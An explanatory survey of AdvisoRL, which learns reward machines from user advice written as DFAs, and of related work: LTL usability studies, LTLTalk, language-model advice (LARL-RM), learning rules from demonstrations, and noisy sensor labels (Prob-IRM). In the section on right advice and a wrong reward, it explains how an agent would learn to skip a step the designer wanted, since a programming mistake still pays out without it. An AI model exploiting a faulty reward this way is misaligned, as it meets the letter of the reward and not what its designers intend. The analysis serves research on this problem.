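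In the office task, AdvisoRL plausibly removes wrong advice quickly. Suppose a user wrongly supplies {a}. If the agent first succeeds without visiting a, AdvisoRL deletes the advice before it has any effect. If the agent happens to visit a on the way, AdvisoRL keeps the advice, and the next reward machine rewards the agent only if it has visited a. The agent then learns to detour through a, and continues to do so until it succeeds without visiting a.

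A task with two rewarded routes would be a harder test. If the advice allowed only the worse route, successes on that route would never contradict the advice, and the agent would have little reason to try the better one. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues had already tested incomplete and misleading advice on grid worlds in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their algorithm was different from AdvisoRL and needed heuristic functions, in addition to the advice, to help the agent follow it. Neider and colleagues cite this work but do not compare AdvisoRL with it.

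### Small tasks and expert advice

Both tasks are small enough for tables of action values. Gavran calls the solver's scalability a significant drawback and says this is why the algorithm needs a list of relevant events from the user. Even with this list, the formula can become very large because it has separate variables for every label. If 20 events can occur in any combination, there are more than a million labels.

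Neider and colleagues also wrote all the advice themselves, knowing the solution to each task. In the office table, each DFA is either the beginning of the correct sequence or all of it. The results therefore show how much AdvisoRL gains from correct expert advice, but not from the advice a typical engineer would write. Neider and colleagues did not run a user study to measure how long people take to write such DFAs or how often they make mistakes. The taxi task suggests that choosing helpful advice can be difficult even for someone who understands the task. The hint "the taxi must go to where the passenger is waiting" is natural and correct, but it corresponds to {e}, which did not lead to the optimal reward.

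## Who can supply the advice, and in what form?

Neider and colleagues already knew how to solve their test tasks, but most users would have to turn partial knowledge into a formal rule. How much that helps them depends on how the algorithm uses the rule.

### How a rule can influence an agent

AdvisoRL uses advice to narrow its hypotheses about an existing reward. Other methods use similar rules to steer the agent's exploration or block its actions.

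In their 2018 work on exploration, Toro Icarte and colleagues let the user write advice in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "eventually get the key, and later reach the door". Their agent learns a model of its environment by trying unfamiliar actions, and the advice affects which one it tries next. The algorithm turns the advice into automata and works out which events would bring them closer to an accepting state. It uses rough distance estimates to pick the unfamiliar action that seems nearest to such an event. It avoids actions that look likely to break the advice, unless it has no others left to try.

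At the end of training, the agent computes its policy from the learned model alone, so bad advice slows learning but does no lasting harm. Even when the advice was to step on every nail, which carries a penalty, the agent slowly approached an optimal policy. With correct, detailed advice about the key and the door, the agent found a decent policy sooner than without advice but took longer to find an optimal one, because it spent less time exploring nearby squares.

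On ten random maps with four rooms each, the agent without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch keys and go to doors was not enough, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid holes and nails worked better, and combining it with other advice worked best.

Shielding treats a rule as a constraint that the agent cannot break, so the agent cannot discover that the rule is wrong. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that constraints can eliminate optimal policies, and they prove that their exploration advice does not eliminate them, at least when every action has a predictable outcome.

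### If the advice is right and the reward is wrong

AdvisoRL treats the rewards it observes as correct. So if the programmed reward doesn't match what the designer wants but the advice does, AdvisoRL keeps the reward and discards the advice. This follows from the deletion rule, not from an experiment.

For example, suppose the designer of the office task wants the agent to visit b, then d, then c. Because of a programming mistake, the environment gives a reward of 100 for visiting d and then c, whether or not the agent has been to b. The designer also supplies the correct advice {b}. Eventually the agent skips b and still receives the reward, so AdvisoRL deletes {b} and learns to skip b every time. This policy is optimal for the programmed reward, but it isn't what the designer wanted.

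Exploration advice would not prevent this either, because the final policy depends only on the rewards. A shield that blocked c until the agent had visited b would prevent it. But if the reward were correct and the rule wrong, the shield would keep the agent from the best policy. The right method therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the rule more than the reward.

When AdvisoRL deletes a DFA, the deletion could still be a useful warning, because AdvisoRL has a trace that earned a reward the user thought impossible. A person could look at the trace and decide whether to correct the advice or the reward.

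### Can people write temporal rules correctly?

Advice can be written as a DFA, which Neider and colleagues expect engineers to know. Neider's 2023 talk also lists regular expressions and LTL. Gavran, another AdvisoRL author, is less optimistic about LTL. Gavran writes that engineers do not commonly use it, and that an important reason is how easy it is to make mistakes.

User studies support this. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested 158 students from a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and checked whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks, most often when translating English into LTL, which is what someone writing advice has to do. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and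 Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found that even experts make mistakes with the version of LTL for finite sequences, which suits episodes that end.

A user could make such a mistake with the advice {bd}. In LTL, F means "eventually" and X means "in the next step", so "eventually b, later d" is F(b ∧ X F d). A user might instead write F b ∧ F d, which also accepts d before b. AdvisoRL would keep this overly permissive rule, and the user would only lose some of the speed-up. The mistake would therefore do less harm in AdvisoRL than in a planner or a shield that applies the formula exactly as written.

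Reading formulas is also difficult. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds time limits and numerical quantities. Participants saw a position in a grid game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to choose that answer, and they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the team to lose. Rewriting the formula as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Asking a user to approve a formula is therefore a weak check,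 whether a person or a program wrote it.

These studies probably overstate how hard it is to write the simplest advice. Siu and colleagues used specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, much longer than "eventually b", and none of the studies tested DFAs. Other evaluations may understate the difficulty. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) describes a survey of 25 people with a scientific or technical background, which tested whether a layered form of LTL is easier to use. The analysis excluded respondents who scored poorly on the objective questions, so the results describe only people who had understood the logic.

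With Gavran's interactive tool, LTLTalk, the user doesn't have to write a formula. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from 7,4", and steers a simulated robot through one example. LTLTalk then generates several formulas that fit the example, including "eventually pick one red item at (7,4)" and "eventually pick one item at (7,4)".

To choose between them, LTLTalk shows the user how the robot would act in new situations, for instance picking up a green item, and the user accepts or rejects each behaviour. This spares the user from judging formulas, which Siu and colleagues' participants found hard. In Gavran's tests, most tasks needed one demonstration, fewer than four accept-or-reject questions and under 20 seconds.

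LTLTalk also needs examples of failure, but Gavran notes that users are confused when asked to show how not to do a task. LTLTalk instead assumes that the user never demonstrates more than necessary, so it treats stopping partway through the demonstration as an example of failure.

A program could convert the resulting formula into an advice DFA. However, the user would have to supply a model of how each action changes the world, because LTLTalk needs one to generate its test situations.

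### Advice from a language model

In 2024, Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues replaced the human adviser with the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo in an algorithm called LARL-RM. The team included four of the six AdvisoRL authors. In their example, a simulated car must drive to intersection J, turn right and continue to intersection b. It must wait for a green light and for cars and pedestrians to clear.

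1. The user tells the language model to act as an expert in American traffic rules and asks how to make a right turn, step by step.
2. A second prompt asks the model to match each step to a given list of events and actions.
3. A third prompt asks for the states and transitions, which define a DFA.
4. LARL-RM uses this DFA as AdvisoRL would use a human's.
5. If the agent earns a positive reward on a sequence that the DFA rejects, LARL-RM adds the sequence to the prompt and requests a new DFA.

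A query budget limits the number of new requests to the language model. Once the budget runs out, LARL-RM ignores any advice that contradicts the traces. The convergence guarantee requires the same minimum episode length as AdvisoRL's, except that n_max now covers every DFA the language model writes. The proof holds even in the worst case for the model's answers, because the budget allows only finitely many of them.

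Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested two driving tasks, with five runs per setting, and report that the language model's advice sped up convergence by 30%. In the second task, the car could earn the reward by any route, but the first DFA required it to pass through J. After a counterexample, the language model produced a DFA that kept only the conditions at b. A person could easily make the same mistake by describing one good route as if it were the only one.

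In an appendix, Neider and co-authors also tested what happens if LARL-RM keeps a wrong DFA instead of requesting a new one. Learning could then take longer than with no advice.

Five runs are few compared with the 30 in the AdvisoRL experiments, and traffic rules are an easy subject for a language model because so much has been written about them. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also long out of date, so its errors are weak evidence about current models. But even a much better model cannot identify which behaviours earn a reward in a private task unless someone describes the task to it.

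More recent work combines a model's knowledge with data. In *Video2STL* (2026), a vision-language model generates temporal specifications for robots, written in STL. Unlike a DFA, an STL formula measures how far the agent is from satisfying or violating it. Under the rule "eventually come within 1 metre of the door", a robot whose closest approach is 0.4 metres scores 0.6, and one whose closest approach is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. A template can leave numbers such as the 1 metre open, and expert trajectories can then be used to set them.

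### Advice from expert demonstrations

People who cannot write a rule may still be able to perform the task. *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning* (Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli, July 2026) presents a method that learns temporal rules from recorded episodes by searching for short formulas that high-scoring episodes satisfy and low-scoring ones violate.

They tested it on RockSample, in which a rover collects rocks of unknown quality on a grid. The reward is 20 for collecting a good rock, -20 for a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. The rover can check a rock before collecting it, but checks from further away are less reliable. The demonstrations came from a handwritten policy that never checked rocks from a distance.

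The method learns one rule for each type of action and converts the rules into automata. When the agent explores, it is more likely to choose actions that bring the automata closer to an accepting state. The rules also adjust the action values when the agent exploits what it has learned, but they do so less as exploration decreases.

Skaisgiris and colleagues tested grids of three sizes, each with five maps and eight random seeds. The temporal advice beat ordinary Q-learning on all of them, and rules learned on small maps also worked on larger ones. Two other kinds of advice learned from an expert, one that ignored time and one that encouraged the agent to persist with an action, did worse than no advice.

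The six rules are also less informative than they first appear, because they mostly express one habit of the expert, which never checks distant rocks. One rule is "if a rock at a distance will eventually be checked, then always move down". Since the expert never meets the condition, this rule holds in every expert episode whichever way the rover moves. Any episode without distant checks satisfies all six rules. The rules still separated good episodes from bad ones almost perfectly.

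An advice DFA must describe what a reward requires, but a demonstration also contains the expert's habits. If an expert always passes a on the way to b, a rule learned from the demonstrations might wrongly require a. This would matter if AdvisoRL used such rules as advice.

### Knowledge about the environment

A person may know how the environment works without knowing what earns a reward. Neider's 2023 talk presents a follow-up project on this situation, *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams*, by Yash Paliwal, Rajarshi Roy, Neider and others. A causal diagram links events to their later consequences. The grid-world example in the talk has three links: after b, e1 never occurs; c leads to k2 five steps later; and after k2, e2 never occurs.

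If the reward required e1, an agent given the first link could end an episode as soon as it reached b. Causal links could also help AdvisoRL's solver, which enforces the advice even on label sequences that cannot occur. Given that e1 never follows b, the solver could ignore every sequence in which it does.

Writing the same fact as an advice DFA would add constraints for the solver instead of removing them. A DFA that rejected the impossible sequences would forbid positive rewards on them, even though the machine's output on those sequences makes no difference.

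Neider and co-authors list several topics for future work, including causal information, finding the high-level events automatically (AdvisoRL leaves this to the user), and more expressive machines, such as machines with counters. A machine with a counter could reward an agent for returning exactly as many parcels as it had collected, however many that was.

### When the labels are wrong

AdvisoRL assumes that someone has chosen the right events and that the agent detects them without error. If a sensor misses b and the agent then completes the task, the trace contains a reward without b, and AdvisoRL permanently deletes the correct advice {b}. If the sensor misses b one time in ten and the agent visits b once per episode, the advice has only a 35% chance of remaining after ten successful episodes.

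The faulty trace also stays in the sample. If the same label sequence later receives a different reward, no reward machine of any size can reproduce both traces, so the search for a larger machine never ends.

Random rewards cause a similar problem. In an example from Neider's talk, an agent fetches tools, visits a gold mine and goes to the market, earning 1.9 in one episode and 2.2 in another. Jan Corazza, Gavran and Neider handle this with a machine that outputs probability distributions. Their solver accepts a machine if every recorded reward lies within δ/2 of the predicted mean, where δ is the width of the noise. The algorithm then corrects the means using all observed rewards. A wrong label is harder to handle because it can also put the machine in the wrong state.

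*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) replaces yes-or-no labels with probabilities. In one of its examples, two of the 108 squares in an office have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time on every square. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that the agent has found some is only 65%, because any of the other 106 squares can produce a false alarm.

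Their algorithm, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy episode. It then looks for the machine that minimizes a combination of complexity and penalties for the sequences it fails to explain. AdvisoRL's method of trying the smallest machines first would not work here, because a tiny machine could be accepted despite failing to explain the difficult sequences, which only add penalties. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start. During an episode, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state, and the algorithm learns a new machine only if the average error becomes too large.

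Parac and colleagues tested their method, Prob-IRM, at sensor confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. They usually added noise only to the sensor for the task's first event. On two office tasks that involved fetching coffee or mail, Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, although it took longer to learn. A method that ignored the noise did well with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones.

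At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but its performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The chance of recording a successful episode with no label errors shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false detections added up until the agent ended the episode too early. They added up more slowly with the learned machine. A person's exact description of a task may therefore not be the best machine for an agent with unreliable sensors.

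Parac and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Verginis and co-authors that extends JIRP. It treats an event as having happened if its probability exceeds a threshold, and gradually improves its estimates of which events occur where. It works best if the agent revisits the same states, so it is difficult to apply when positions vary continuously. When Parac and colleagues tried such thresholds in Prob-IRM with 80% sensor confidence, 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event and made learning impossible.

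In another test, they replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Prob-IRM then did only slightly worse than the agent with the handwritten machine, but neither reached optimal performance. The classifiers learned to detect events that a person had already chosen, so someone still had to know that coffee was relevant to the task.
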